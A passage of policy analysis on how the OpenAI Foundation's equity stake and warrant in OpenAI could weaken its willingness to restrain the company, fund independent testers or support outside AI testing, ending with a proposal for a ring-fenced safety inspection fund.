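Taylor presented the link between the company's value and the Foundation's budget as a benefit, since commercial success pays for philanthropy. The same link also gives the Foundation a reason not to restrain the company. A 1 percent fall in the share price costs the Foundation about $1.4 billion, more than the total of all the grants it approved from April through November 2026. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that the Foundation's governance had alarmed nonprofit leaders more than its size had.

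The rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests covers safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain points out that it doesn't explicitly cover others, such as lobbying. Suppose the company wants to oppose a law that would require outside testing of AI models and lower the company's value by 3 percent. The Foundation could tell the company to support the law, at a cost to itself of about $4.2 billion. Directors who had promised that money to hospitals might sincerely believe that opposing the law was the charitable choice.

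Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant encourages speed, because it pays nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold. Near that threshold, a small fall in the price could wipe out the warrant's entire value to the Foundation, while a risky decision that raised the price could be worth billions. The long wait weakens this incentive for now. A reckless launch that caused a disaster in 2028 would probably make a tenfold gain by 2040 less likely, so a patient shareholder has some reason to be careful. This reasoning is less reassuring about a catastrophe that would leave no one alive to collect the gain.

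The Novo Nordisk Foundation shows that an owner with a large stake will use its power. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had collapsed, the foundation pushed out most of the company's outside directors because it wanted faster change. That may have been right for a drug company losing ground to Eli Lilly. An AI company falling behind its competitors could face the same demand from its owner, and meeting it could leave less time for safety tests.

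Outside groups that the Foundation funds would have the same problem. Stan argues that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If a tester's report lowered OpenAI's share price, the Foundation would have less money to renew the tester's grant.

Selling shares would weaken the incentive but not remove it. If the Foundation moved half its equity into a broad mix of other investments, a fall in OpenAI's price would cost it about half as much, but the warrant would still reward only extreme growth. The Foundation could first protect the most sensitive work by setting aside $500 million, about 0.4 percent of its equity. This would give the safety committee $50 million a year for ten years to pay its own inspectors, and a delay they recommended could not reduce their budget.
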